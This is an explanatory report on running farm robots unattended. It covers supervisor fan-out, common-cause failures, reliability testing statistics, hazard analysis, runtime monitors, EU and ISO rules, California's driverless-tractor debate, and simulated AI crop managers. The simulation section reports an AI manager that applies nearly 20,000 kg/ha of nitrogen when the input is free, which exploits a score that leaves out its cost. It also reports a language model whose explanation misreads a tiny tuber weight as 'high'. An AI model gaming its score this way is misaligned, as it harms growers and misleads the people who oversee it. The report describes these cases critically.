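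Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate at once the fan-out. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it as (NT + IE)/IE. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably without attention, and interaction effort (IE) is roughly how long the person spends on it each time it needs attention. With a neglect time of 120 minutes and an interaction effort of 3 minutes, the fan-out is 41. This is an upper limit, because a person operating 41 such robots would have no free time.

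In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood (2004) measured fan-out with simulated robots. Eight people each guided up to 18 robots through mazes to find 10 targets. They kept an average of 1.5 robots busy when the robots stopped at obstacles, and 5.1 when the robots could plan a route around them. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the figure for the planning robots nearly doubled, to 9.1. A farm's fan-out would presumably also drop when conditions get harder.

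The experiments also revealed a weakness in the formula. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but this overestimated it, because people stepped in early when they saw trouble coming or did not trust the robot. Each interaction also tended to take more effort when more robots were active. They suggest this is because the person spends longer choosing which robot to help and working out what it was doing. Their simulated robots never crashed, so real operators may trust their machines less and check them more often. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts fan-out more accurately than models based on neglect time.

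With road vehicles, the number of machines per supervisor depends heavily on what the supervisor does. Madadi, Nadi and Correia (2023), in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations*, simulated Dutch trucks that people drive remotely. Avoiding all delays took up to 0.6 operators per truck, so one person could cover fewer than two trucks. Remote staff at the driverless-taxi company Waymo advise the cars, which drive themselves. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty for 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles each.

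You can't tell from that ratio how often the cars need help. Waymo's fleet drives over four million miles a week. At that mileage, 70 people could answer a 3-minute call every 17 miles, but a fleet that called a hundred times less often could also have 70 people on staff. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say.

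### When machines fail together

Thirty machines that fail independently will practically never all call within the same ten minutes. If each has an M of 2 hours, its chance of calling in that time is about 8%, so the chance that all 30 call is 0.08^30, or less than one in 10^32. If they do all call at once, the reason is almost always a common-cause failure, which is one event that disables many machines, or a machine and its backup, at the same time. Lost positioning corrections, a faulty software update or a dust storm could have this effect.

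Goodall assumes that a driverless car needs help once every 397 hours, as often as Waymo's test cars in California handed over control in 2018, and that each case takes five minutes. At that rate, 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, so an event that stopped all of them would overwhelm the whole country's operators.

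Some systems send out requests in large groups by design. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) analyses a system in which a car approaching an uncertain situation sends many simulated versions of it to different people at once. The model increases staff in proportion to the size of these batches, because the average call rate is a poor guide to the peak. A farm can't keep 30 people on call for one bad night, but it can decide in advance which machines to restart first and make sure the others can wait safely.

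Backups have the same problem. Suppose a greenhouse has two irrigation pumps and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given night. If they fail independently, both fail on one night in 10,000. But suppose one in ten of each pump's failures comes from something they share, such as the power supply. The chance of losing both rises to about 0.1% from the shared cause plus 0.008% from coincidence, or roughly one night in 900. Engineers call the shared fraction, here 10%, the beta factor. A third pump on the same power supply would hardly reduce this risk, so a generator for one of the existing pumps would be more useful.

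Separate power supplies and housings can make hardware failures nearly independent, but Butler and Finelli argue that the same can't be assumed of software. In their example, three versions of a program run once per second and vote on each output, and each version has a one-in-a-million chance of error per run. The majority would be wrong about once in 100 million hours if the errors were independent, but could be wrong as often as about once in 100 hours if they were not. Knight and Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found that versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Identical tractors all run the same software, so an image that causes an error in one will probably cause an error in all of them.

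### What trouble-free hours can prove

If a machine runs for n hours without a failure, its maker can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It holds because a machine with failure rate r has an exp(−rn) chance of running n hours without a failure, and that chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3. To show that M is at least 195 hours, the illustrative tractor would have to work about 585 hours, or 59 ten-hour nights, without an intervention. One intervention during the test would raise the multiplier from 3 to about 4.7 and the required running time to 925 hours.

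The 95% means that a worse machine would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test, not that this machine has a 95% chance of being good enough.

Such a test is practical for interventions but usually not for deaths and serious injuries. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers, who cause 1.09 per 100 million miles. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same fleet.

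Butler and Finelli had reached a similar conclusion about aircraft software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours, so even 10,000 copies running continuously would run for an average of 114 years before one failed. They also considered extrapolating from the drop in failure rate as engineers fix bugs. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend held, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

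Farm machines don't need to meet aircraft standards for most of their work. If a cultivator jams, the farm loses a night's tillage, and one season is long enough for an engineer to measure how often that happens. But a driverless tractor can kill someone. If the acceptable rate were one serious accident per million hours, 30 tractors working 1,000 hours a year would have to run for a century without a serious accident to show that they met that rate.

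All these calculations assume that the test conditions match the working conditions. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, the safety engineer Bishop (2016) pointed out that about a million miles would be enough to compare crashes instead of deaths. Thomas replied that this holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as for human drivers. After six hundred trouble-free hours on dry, square fields, we would still know little about how a machine handles wet clay. Strictly speaking, a software update also restarts the count, because the old hours were run on a different program.

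### How often the next failure will be new

A log of past interventions can also help estimate how often new kinds of intervention will be needed. The Good-Turing estimate of this rate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations (*Cardinality Estimation Meets Good-Turing*, 2015). Good and Turing developed the method while trying to break the Enigma cipher (*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, 2022). If many kinds of intervention have occurred only once, there are probably many more that haven't occurred yet.

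Suppose a maker has logged 200 interventions, 14 of them of kinds that occurred only once. The chance that the next one will be of a new kind is about 14/200, or 7%. With an M of 20 hours, a single tractor would have a new kind of failure about every 286 hours. A fleet of 30 tractors works 300 hours in one 10-hour night, so its supervisor should expect about one new kind of failure every night, even if each farmer rarely sees one.

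The estimate depends on how people sort the failures. The log has few singletons if "blocked hose" is one kind of failure, but many if every hose position and type of debris counts separately. Failures should be sorted by what the machine can do about them, so two blockages count as the same kind only if the same procedure clears both. The method also assumes that the next failures come from the same mix as the old ones, which a new crop or season may change. And it estimates only the combined chance of all the unseen kinds, so it can't show whether the next one will be a harmless stop or a fire.

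Encountering a situation once may not prepare a machine to handle it again. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to situations that have occurred fewer times than a chosen minimum. If a clog detector needed 20 examples to work reliably, the blind spot would include every kind of clog with fewer than 20, including kinds engineers had seen before.

### Can other evidence replace test hours?

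Developers reply that they judge a machine by simulations, near misses and knowledge of its design as well as by test hours, and that this other evidence can shorten the test.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how much credit prior evidence deserves. An assessor starts with a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The assessor doesn't have to say anything more precise, and the method uses whichever pattern of beliefs fits that statement and gives the least favourable result. After n hours without a failure, their theorem gives a confidence of at least

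θ × exp(−εn) / [θ × exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) × exp(−pn)]

that the rate is no higher than p, the limit the assessor wants to establish.

Suppose the maker wants 95% confidence that M is at least 195 hours, and the design target was ten times that. If the assessor was already 90% confident that the design met its target, 162 trouble-free hours are enough, compared with 585 under the rule of three. If the assessor was only 50% confident, 638 hours are needed, so the prior evidence does not shorten the test. (The two methods' confidence levels are not quite equivalent, because the 95% here is the probability that the claim is true.) Much of the reduction in testing therefore depends on how well the assessor can justify the 90%.

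Engineers can reasonably have strong prior confidence that a machine will stop safely. Zhao and colleagues note that a subsystem that only brings a vehicle to a halt can be simple enough to avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They have no comparable way to verify in advance that a machine will work through the night without help, which depends on the cameras, the learned software and the implement all coping with whatever happens.

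Near misses help in estimating injury rates because they are more common than accidents. If a tractor stops dangerously close to a person once in 10,000 hours, and there is one injury for every 100 such stops, the injury rate is about one in a million hours. An operator with a modest fleet can measure the near-miss rate within a year or so, but the ratio of injuries to near misses is usually a guess, and any error in it makes the estimated injury rate wrong by the same factor.

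The records also have to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either lets a vehicle continue or intervenes. It can fail by stopping the vehicle needlessly or by missing a danger. They found that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. The type can be hard to determine, because after a stop nobody can observe what would have happened without it. On a farm, missed problems are also the most likely to be absent from the log, because a tractor that doesn't detect a clog won't call for help.

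In theory, simulation can reduce the hours most. Engineers make a rare event, such as a burst hose, 100 times more common in the simulator, count the resulting failures and divide by 100. This gives the right answer if the simulator has the correct frequency of burst hoses and reproduces their effects accurately. It can't cover events missing from the simulator, which are the unseen events whose probability the Good–Turing method estimates.

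The reply is therefore convincing for familiar disruptions, whose frequency and effects engineers can check against field records, but much weaker for common-cause failures, which stop all the machines at once. Thirty tractors working for one summer provide thirty machine-seasons of evidence about loose bolts. But because they share the same weather, satellites and software updates, they provide only about one season of evidence about common-cause failures. By the rule of three, a year without a mass stoppage is evidence only that such stoppages happen less than about three times a year.

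## How machines are designed to run unattended

No maker can run a machine long enough to see every rare failure, so engineers also search the design for possible failures before the machine is put into use. When they find one, they can change the design to prevent it, limit the harm it does or leave it for a person to deal with.

### Finding failures on paper

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a machine part by part, lists the ways each one can fail and works out what would happen as a result. The table shows this for a few parts of an imaginary robot that drives through a field at night and sprays individual weeds.

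| What fails | Effect if nothing responds | How the robot could notice | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nozzle blocks | Weeds survive in a strip that the app reports as sprayed | Flow is lower than it should be | Flush the nozzle once, then record the strip and call |
| A valve sticks open | The crop gets an overdose and the tank runs dry | Liquid still flows after the command to close | Switch off the pump and call |
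| Mud covers a camera | The robot misses weeds, and perhaps a person | The image is blurred and disagrees with the lidar | Stop, rinse the lens and check again |
| Position corrections drop out | The robot sprays the wrong row or leaves the field | The receiver reports lower accuracy | Stop until accuracy returns |
| The main computer freezes | The robot keeps obeying its last command | A separate timer gets no signal | Cut power to the wheels and the pump |
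| The crop looks unfamiliar | The robot sprays crop plants as weeds | It classes far more plants as weeds than usual | Stop spraying and send pictures |

What happens after a nozzle blocks depends largely on whether the machine detects it, as with a clogged cultivator. Without a flow meter, the farmer learns about the blockage only when the weeds keep growing.

Teams often rank the rows by scoring severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplying the scores. This can rank a dangerous failure below a minor one. A frozen computer that could cause the machine to run someone over might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40, while a blocked nozzle might score 4 × 5 × 5 = 100. Careful teams deal with the most severe rows first, whatever their product.

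FMEA examines one failure at a time, but many accidents require several. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to its causes. For the sprayer to hit a person standing in its path, the cameras must miss the person and the bumper must then fail to stop the robot. If each independently fails once in 100 encounters, both fail once in 10,000. But the cameras and the bumper depend on the same brakes. If the brakes fail once in 1,000 stops, they cause about ten times as many collisions as the cameras and bumper failing together, so a better camera would prevent few collisions.

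Harm can also occur when no part has failed. Deere's tractor restarts by itself once dust has cleared, which is usually sensible but could injure someone who has walked up to wipe the cameras. Engineers can look for such cases with system-theoretic process analysis, which examines the machine's commands instead of its parts. For each command, they work out what happens if the controller omits it, gives it at the wrong moment or holds it too long.

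Engineers then collect the results in a safety case, a written argument that the machine is safe enough for a particular use. Its main claim might be that the sprayer will not seriously injure anyone while driving at up to 2 miles per hour in a fenced field. Engineers support that claim with narrower ones, and for each they state the evidence, such as brake tests, and the assumptions, such as a locked gate. A critic can then challenge each claim, piece of evidence or assumption separately.

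Showing that a robot will get its work done requires a separate argument from the safety case, based on how often the robot recovers and how soon someone can reach it when it doesn't.

### Protections, from the field boundary inwards

The simplest protection is to keep the machine slow and inside a boundary. A machine that travels at v metres per second, takes t seconds to react and brakes at a metres per second squared stops in vt + v²/2a metres. If it reacts in half a second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared, it needs about 7.5 metres to stop from 12 miles per hour and 0.6 metres from 2 miles per hour. A lighter machine also does less harm in a collision. The Thorvald robots that treat vines with ultraviolet light in California weigh about 900 pounds each, roughly a tenth as much as a tractor and sprayer, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

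A boundary stored in software is only as accurate as the machine's position reading, so a receiver error of three metres shifts the boundary by three metres. Designers can leave a margin along the edge and stop the machine when positioning accuracy drops, as OutRun does.

If the software misses an obstacle, a pressure-sensitive bumper can still stop the machine. Usually, a current runs constantly through the bumper circuit, and any break cuts power to the drive. A torn cable therefore also stops the machine. Because this process does not involve the software, a bug cannot prevent it. But the machine has to stop within the depth of the bumper. Even if the circuit reacts in a tenth of a second, stopping takes about 20 centimetres from 2 miles per hour and more than 5 metres from 12. Bumpers therefore suit small, slow robots, while a tractor at tillage speed has to detect people from a distance.

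A duplicate sensor provides a backup if one fails. But dust that blinds one camera will also blind a second, so a camera and a radar make a better pair. The designer must then decide whether the machine should stop when only one of them detects a person. A machine that does will miss fewer people but make more unnecessary stops than one that requires both sensors to agree. Adding a third sensor allows a majority vote but costs more.

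A watchdog timer protects against a frozen computer. The timer counts down, and the main program has to keep resetting it, for example every tenth of a second. If the program hangs, the count reaches zero and a relay cuts the power. The timer can't detect a program that runs normally but calculates the wrong steering angle.

A runtime monitor, a separate program that checks the machine while it works, can also catch some wrong answers. It then triggers a stop, a recovery routine or a call for help. The monitor needs rules only for what must never happen, not for how to spray. For the sticking valve, the rule could be "if liquid flows half a second after the command to close, switch off the pump". Engineers can test a rule like this thoroughly, which they cannot do with the neural network that finds the weeds.

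Monitors can also be designed to predict problems. *A systematic approach to the development of long-term autonomous robotic systems* (Bohne, Parthasarathy and Kisliuk, 2023) describes a battery monitor for a robot that surveys canola plots. The monitor continuously estimates the energy needed to drive back to the charging station and adds a fixed reserve. When the battery falls below that total, the monitor interrupts the work and sends the robot back to charge. If the remaining charge won't get it there safely, the robot calls a person while it still has power.

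### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

None of these rules helps when a working camera shows something the network never learned to recognize. One simple detector raises an alarm when the network gives no class a high probability, but networks can give a very high probability to a class even when the image is unlike anything in their training. Other detectors compare the network's internal summary of an image with the summaries of its training images, or run several separately trained networks and check whether their outputs differ.

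All of these machines need a threshold for raising an alarm, and it is hard to choose one for a machine that runs all night. At 20 images per second, a detector that wrongly flags one image in 10,000 raises about 58 false alarms in eight hours. The designer can make the machine respond only to detections that last a full second, so that it ignores most passing moths, but a tractor at 12 miles per hour then travels 5.4 metres before it responds.

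An unfamiliar image can also be harmless. Frost on the leaves, for example, may look strange but make no difference to the work. The machine still needs flow meters and force sensors to detect faults that don't show up on camera.

### Recovering without a person

When a monitor finds a problem, the machine can stop, try a recovery routine such as lifting a clogged cultivator, or continue in a degraded mode, with reduced speed or fewer functions. The sprayer could shut off one section of its boom, finish the rest of the field and leave a map of the missed strips.

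The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) built such a system for the canola robot. In *Execution Monitoring for Long-Term Autonomous Mobile Robots in Outdoor Scenarios*, Bohne and Kisliuk sort problems by whether the robot can recognise and solve them. In a "contingency", the robot recognises the problem and solves it. In a "catastrophe", it recognises the problem but cannot solve it, so it calls an operator. In the worst class, it doesn't notice the problem. Without monitoring, all the problems they studied belonged to the worst class, and they aimed to move each one into a better class.

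The list has thirteen kinds of problem, including failed charging, extreme weather, lost connections, blocked routes and mapping errors. Monitors run alongside the robot's work plan. When one detects a minor problem, the robot suspends the plan and tries a fix. If the fix works, the robot resumes where it left off; otherwise it notifies the operator. Resuming can be difficult because the attempted fix uses battery charge, and the rest of the plan may no longer be feasible.

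Bohne and Kisliuk report that simple fixes often help, such as waiting briefly, restarting a component, shifting position slightly or repeating the task. Outdoors, the second attempt rarely meets exactly the same conditions as the first. Retrying therefore suits a robot that failed to dock because it approached at a slightly wrong angle. It is much less suitable for a cultivator full of sunflower stalks because each attempt pushes the heap further, so a designer would want to limit the number of tries.

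In tests of the system, a simulated robot ran for five hours at a time, with a random fault injected about every 21 minutes. Eight of ten runs finished. The other two ended because the robot could not dock at its charging station, though the monitor detected the problem and called for help. Runs contained 13.75 injected faults on average, and the system responded as expected about 96% of the time. It sometimes reported position errors that did not exist, and it twice missed a disagreement between the distances measured at the wheels and by satellite.

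These are good results for the monitoring logic, but they are weaker evidence about how a robot would cope alone in a field. The experiment injected only faults that the robot could in principle solve, and the designers had already written a monitor for each one. The weather tests simulated only a message that a storm had arrived, not the storm itself. All ten runs also drew their faults from the same random seed, so they are not fully independent. Even if they were, eight successes in ten would be compatible with a true success rate of about 44% to 97%.

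In the earlier battery study, the robot completed three runs without failure and spent 97% of its time on autonomous tasks. Unexpected energy use was the only disturbance in those runs. Bohne and colleagues treated five simulated hours as equivalent to a week of surveying because they skipped the days when the robot waits in its station. A real week would include those days, with their rain and cold nights. Neither study tested the complete system on the physical robot.

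### When stopping does the damage

The canola robot can safely stop working, because the plants will still be there tomorrow. If a ventilation fan in a closed barn stops, the animals keep producing heat and moisture, and on a hot night they may die before anyone wakes up. Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault leaves it in a harmless state and fail-operational if it keeps doing the essential job after a fault. Tractors mostly need fail-safe designs, while at least some equipment in barns and greenhouses needs to be fail-operational.

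Milking needs both a safe stop and a backup. A milking robot that detects a fault in its arm should stop the arm, take the cups off and open the gate so that the cow can leave. This keeps that cow safe, but the other cows' udders keep filling, so the herd needs a second robot or a person with a milking machine within hours.

For some equipment, no resting position is safe in all conditions. A spring can close an irrigation valve when the power fails, which prevents a flood but leaves the plants dry. A spring that opens the valve has the opposite effect. Roof vents that open when the power fails keep a greenhouse from overheating in July but may freeze the crop in January. The designer has to choose the position that causes harm more slowly and make sure someone can respond before the harm occurs.

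From that comparison, the designer can work out how long a backup must last. If plants can survive two hours without water and a repair takes eight, a pump alarm alone will not save them. A greenhouse that uses 500 litres an hour could water the crop throughout the repair from a raised 4,000-litre tank, which works by gravity and needs neither electricity nor software.

When an AI system sets the temperature or watering schedule, the crop's basic protection should not depend on that system. A thermostat wired directly to the fans can switch them on at 30°C whatever the AI system commands. A local controller can keep following the last valid schedule if the connection drops, and reject any command outside limits set by the grower. These devices are crude, but they also protect the crop when the hardware is working and the AI system makes a bad decision.

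Standby equipment can fail while nobody is using it. Suppose a generator develops a hidden fault once every five years on average. If the farmer tests it once a year, a fault goes unnoticed for about six months on average, and the generator has about a 10% chance of not working when the power fails. Monthly tests reduce that to under 1%. The chance is approximately λτ/2, where λ is the fault rate and τ is the time between tests. Automatic test runs are therefore among the most useful features of an unattended greenhouse, provided that someone reads the results.

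### Calculating the risk to fruit pickers

Other machines work around people all day, such as robots that can carry trays for pickers in British soft-fruit production. These robots couldn't make their deliveries if they stopped whenever a person came near. The University of York's *Medium-Sized AGV for soft-fruit Production (MeSAPro)* describes a project that worked out safety requirements for them. It says the work is needed because agricultural workers make up 1% of Britain's workforce but suffer 20% of its workplace deaths.

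The University of Lincoln and Saga Robotics, the maker of Thorvald, worked together on the project from 2020 to 2022. The researchers used probabilistic model checking, in which an engineer describes the robot and the person as a set of states, such as "robot approaching, picker not detected", with a probability for each step from one state to another. A program then calculates the exact probability of an injury across all possible sequences of steps. A simulation would only sample those sequences and might miss rare ones.

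In *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots* (2024), Guevara, Khalid and colleagues applied the method to harvesting, tray transport, crop monitoring and ultraviolet treatment. They focused on what happens when part of the robot's safety system fails, and varied the failure probabilities to see how the risk of injury changed.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a farm robot's camera misses a picker in 2% of encounters, the bumper then fails in 5% of those cases, and the picker then fails to step aside in 1%. The risk is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01, or one injury per 100,000 encounters. With 50 encounters a day, the robot would cause about 0.05 injuries in a 100-day season. If the camera is broken for two of those days and nobody notices, the risk on those days is 50 times higher, which adds another 0.05 injuries, about as many as in the rest of the season. A check that finds a dead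 camera within a minute would therefore prevent more injuries than a camera that misses half as many people.

The type of work also changes what counts as a safe stop. A robot carrying trays is harmless once it stands still, but one that treats plants with ultraviolet light must also switch off its lamps, or it will keep exposing anyone or anything beside it. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) uses model checking early in development, when engineers can still change the design easily.

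The Lincoln Centre for Autonomous Systems reported that it was integrating MeSAPro's protective measures into the software of commercial Thorvald robots, and showed a navigation system that takes account of people during tray transport. The calculated risks remain theoretical, though. Checking them would require counting how often pickers and robots meet on working farms and how often each layer of protection fails there.

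### Hazards missing from the list

Model checking can prove that a robot never drives while its bumper circuit is open. The proof holds for every sequence of events in the model, but the model may not include a worker bridging the circuit with wire because the bumper kept catching on weeds. If the model assumes that pickers are always standing, the result doesn't apply to one kneeling behind a row of plants. A hazard analysis has the same limit, since it covers only the hazards that someone on the team thought of.

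The numbers can be wrong even when the list is complete. The calculation above multiplies the failure probabilities of the camera, bumper and picker as if they were independent, and the program will return a precise answer whether or not they are. Mud on the front of the robot could disable both the camera and the bumper, and a picker who has worked beside a reliable robot for a month may stop looking up.

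New protections can also cause new failures. Every monitor adds false alarms, like the nonexistent position errors reported in the DFKI tests, and a recovery routine that reverses the robot creates a hazard behind it. The team then has to analyse the machine again with the new protection in place.

Engineers can turn some assumptions into checks. If the safety case assumes a top speed of 2 miles per hour, a runtime monitor can measure the speed and stop the robot when it goes faster. The machine then at least detects when it has left the conditions the proof covers. A monitor can't check other assumptions this way, such as the assumption that two sensors fail independently.

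A tractor can handle many obstacles that its designers didn't foresee by stopping and asking a person for help. A barn fan can't do the same, because the barn needs moving air even during an unforeseen fault. Independent backups help, but not if the same cause disables them along with the main system. Design analysis is therefore more trustworthy as evidence that a tractor will stop safely than as evidence that a greenhouse will keep running.

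### International and European rules

The main international standard for driverless farm machines is ISO 18497, which has had four parts since 2024. The final draft of Part 1 (ISO, 2024) sets out design principles under headings such as start-up, operator presence, obstacle protection, monitoring, and faults and failures. ISO 18497-2 (2024) covers systems that protect people and objects in the machine's path. CEN's *EN ISO 18497-3* (2024), the European edition of Part 3, covers the zones in which machines may work autonomously. ISO 18497-4 (2024) covers verification and validation.

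Part 1 does not use the six levels of automation applied to cars, because farm machines combine too many different functions for one scale. It leaves detailed requirements to later standards for particular kinds of machine, and it excludes forestry and public roads. It mainly addresses injury to operators and bystanders. A robot could meet the standard and still miss half the weeds, because the standard leaves it to buyers to judge whether a machine finishes the job.

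On 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive. It covers software, autonomous functions and protection against tampering. Its annex also requires autonomous mobile machines to have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and stop or restart it remotely. The machine may not operate when that function is inactive. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that some high-risk machinery needs an outside assessment, while makers can assess lower-risk products themselves. Machines that reach the market before 20 January 2027 follow the old directive.

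The law changed again before it applied. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes an amendment in force since 27 July 2026. Until then, a vision system that detects people could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the EU's AI Act, with a separate assessment for each. The amendment exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and requires the European Commission to add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028. Makers can use the AI Act's standards in the meantime. The Commission has not yet adopted the new requirements, so it is unclear how strict they will be.

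CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), which the farm machinery makers' association published with other industry groups, asked the Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027, when a separate EU law on the security of digital products takes full effect. The machine-tool association CECIMO, which published the same appeal, stressed the cost of complying twice and the shortage of experts at small firms. *Joint industry position cybersecurity AI related provisions* also asked for at least 24 more months before the assessment rules for AI systems apply. The consultancy IBF Solutions noted the late arrival of a technical standard on protection against tampering. EUROGIP's August summary and a memo published by the Northern Ireland Assembly still gave January 2027 as the Regulation's starting date.

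The makers have a reasonable point about duplicate paperwork. But anyone who steals a remote supervisor's password could use it to restart a tractor, and a delay would let makers sell machines without the new protection for most of another year.

### California's operator rule

California's workplace safety code, in a rule from the 1970s, still requires self-propelled farm equipment to have an operator at the controls whenever it moves under its own power. The operator may stand elsewhere if the machine travels at no more than 2 miles per hour and the controls are within 10 feet and easy to reach, according to the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Petition File No. 571 Board Staff Review* (2019). The same review gives a robotic milker as an example of a truly autonomous machine, so the difficulty of fitting such machines into the rule dates back to at least 2019.

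The Cal/OSHA Standards Board has denied two petitions to change it. In response to the first, from 2019, Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, found a "dearth of empirical study". The tractor maker Monarch filed the second in December 2021, while it was running a trial under a temporary exemption. In a proposed decision, the board found too little data to show that the tractor was as safe as one with a human operator. Several board members also objected that the trial had left out farmworkers' unions. "You have to have representative workers involved in this at some point," the chair, David Thomas, said in Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA board blocks driverless tractors in California*.

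Growers answer that the rule puts people in danger. Agri-Pulse's *Driverless tractors stoke fear mongering at Cal/OSHA* reports that a Cal/OSHA engineer counted 14 tractor deaths from 2017 to 2022, nine of them from crushing. Michael Miiller of the state's winegrape growers' association told the board that putting a driver on an autonomous tractor adds a chance of human error. Labour representatives worried about lost connections, hacking and broken sensors. The two sides are mostly talking about different people. Taking the driver off the tractor certainly protects them from a rollover, but whether it makes the tractor safer for a worker in the next row depends on the sensors and brakes.

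An advisory committee of growers, makers, unions and researchers met three times, most recently in August 2025. It found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors anywhere, because accident reports don't separate them from ordinary ones. Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA's plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* describes four options from the agency's staff:

- allow only light, slow, low-powered machines in fields with people
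- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing
- require state approval before a machine goes on sale, and prompt reports of accidents and near misses
- make no new rule and keep granting individual exemptions

Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau said that the ban makes no sense when similar machines already run without riders in parks and along roads. Miiller predicted that applications from dozens of makers would overwhelm the agency, and the investor Connie Bowen said that start-ups funded for 18 months could not survive a year's wait for a permit. Rob Carrion, representing the operating engineers' union, asked for more information on incidents and near misses. Shutske and other safety experts proposed boundaries, warnings to workers, recorders for near misses and a performance review of each model that will work near people.

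Miiller told The Mendocino Voice that the process had reached an impasse because unions want data from California workplaces and the law prevents anyone from collecting it. That is only partly true, since exemptions exist for this purpose. But until late 2025 only Monarch had gone through with one, and in November 2025 it laid off 97 workers at its two Livermore sites. Deaths are too rare for one company's trial to have shown whether driverless tractors kill fewer people. The trial could have measured near misses and needless stops, which would also be the most useful things to record in the states that already allow these machines. Records from those states would only partly apply to California, because a tractor tilling an empty Midwestern field meets far fewer people than one in a Californian vineyard at harvest.

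As of 31 August 2026, the board had not given notice of a new rule. Agri-Pulse reports that a Cal/OSHA memo permits driverless machines where no workers are in the danger zone, and Angela Godwin, Mendocino County's agricultural commissioner, considers night work by Thorvald robots consistent with that. But when a robot stops at 2 a.m. and a worker walks out to free a wheel, the field is no longer empty, and the worker's safety depends on whether the robot can start moving by itself.

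## Simulated farms managed by AI under changed conditions

On a real farm, an AI manager's decisions take a season to show their results, and a bad decision can kill the crop. Researchers therefore do much of their testing on simulated farms, where a maize season takes about a third of a second. They can also repeat a simulated season with only the weather changed, which is impossible on a real farm.

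### What a crop simulator computes

*WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) simulates a field one day at a time using WOFOST, a crop growth model from Wageningen in the Netherlands. For each day, the model takes sunlight, temperature and rain from historical weather records. It calculates how much new plant material the leaves can make from that light, and reduces the amount if the plants are short of water, nitrogen, phosphorus or potassium. It then divides the new material among roots, stems, leaves and grain, moves the crop towards maturity at a speed that depends on temperature, and updates the water and nutrients left in the soil.

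The simulator tracks 203 values for the crop and soil and seven for the weather. An AI manager typically receives about 15 of them, such as soil moisture, rainfall and the fertiliser applied so far. It then either does nothing or orders an amount of water or of one nutrient, and the simulator carries out the order immediately and in full. The manager's score is usually the yield, often minus the cost of the inputs.

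Some of these managers are reinforcement learners, neural networks that play through many simulated seasons and become more likely to repeat whatever earned a higher score. Others are language models, which get the readings as text and can start without practice. *AgriManager* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) includes one decision by a language model, from day 140 of a simulated potato season. The soil has 0.011 kilograms of available potassium per hectare. The tubers weigh only 27 kilograms per hectare, while a good season ends with thousands. The model orders 40 kilograms of potassium, which is sensible because the soil has practically none left. But its explanation also calls the weight of the tubers "high" and treats it as a sign of a strong harvest. Someone who saw only the order would miss that mistake, which could lead to a bad order on another day.

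Simulated crops only approximate real ones. Solow and colleagues fitted the timing part of their model to field records of grapevines, and its typical error across ten varieties was still 4.4 days for bud break and 7.4 days for the start of ripening. They advise caution in applying what an AI system learns in the simulator to a real field.

AI managers can also overuse inputs whose cost is left out of the score. In *CROPS* (2024), one AI manager of a simulated maize field applied 19,920 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare when nitrogen was free. It harvested 10,865 kilograms, almost exactly what the same method harvested with 200 kilograms of nitrogen when nitrogen had a price. On a real field, the larger dose would kill the maize.

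### A learner that had practised only one season

*Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI* (Kaushik, Tan and Yu, 2026) compares a reinforcement learner with a language-model system at managing simulated wheat. The reinforcement learner trained in a setting with South Dakota's weather from 2000. The researchers then moved both systems to a second setting, with a different soil and the weather of 1984 near the French–Belgian border.

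The language-model system had no practice in either place. It divides the work among copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. One copy summarises the readings, one proposes an action, one adjusts the amount and one reviews the result. A conventional program blocks invalid orders.

| | Reinforcement learner | Language-model system |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting: yield | 5,976 kg/ha | 4,152 kg/ha |
| Familiar setting: nitrogen | 554 kg/ha | 68 kg/ha |
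| Familiar setting: irrigation | 141 cm | 21 cm |
| New setting: yield | 110 kg/ha | 6,519 kg/ha |
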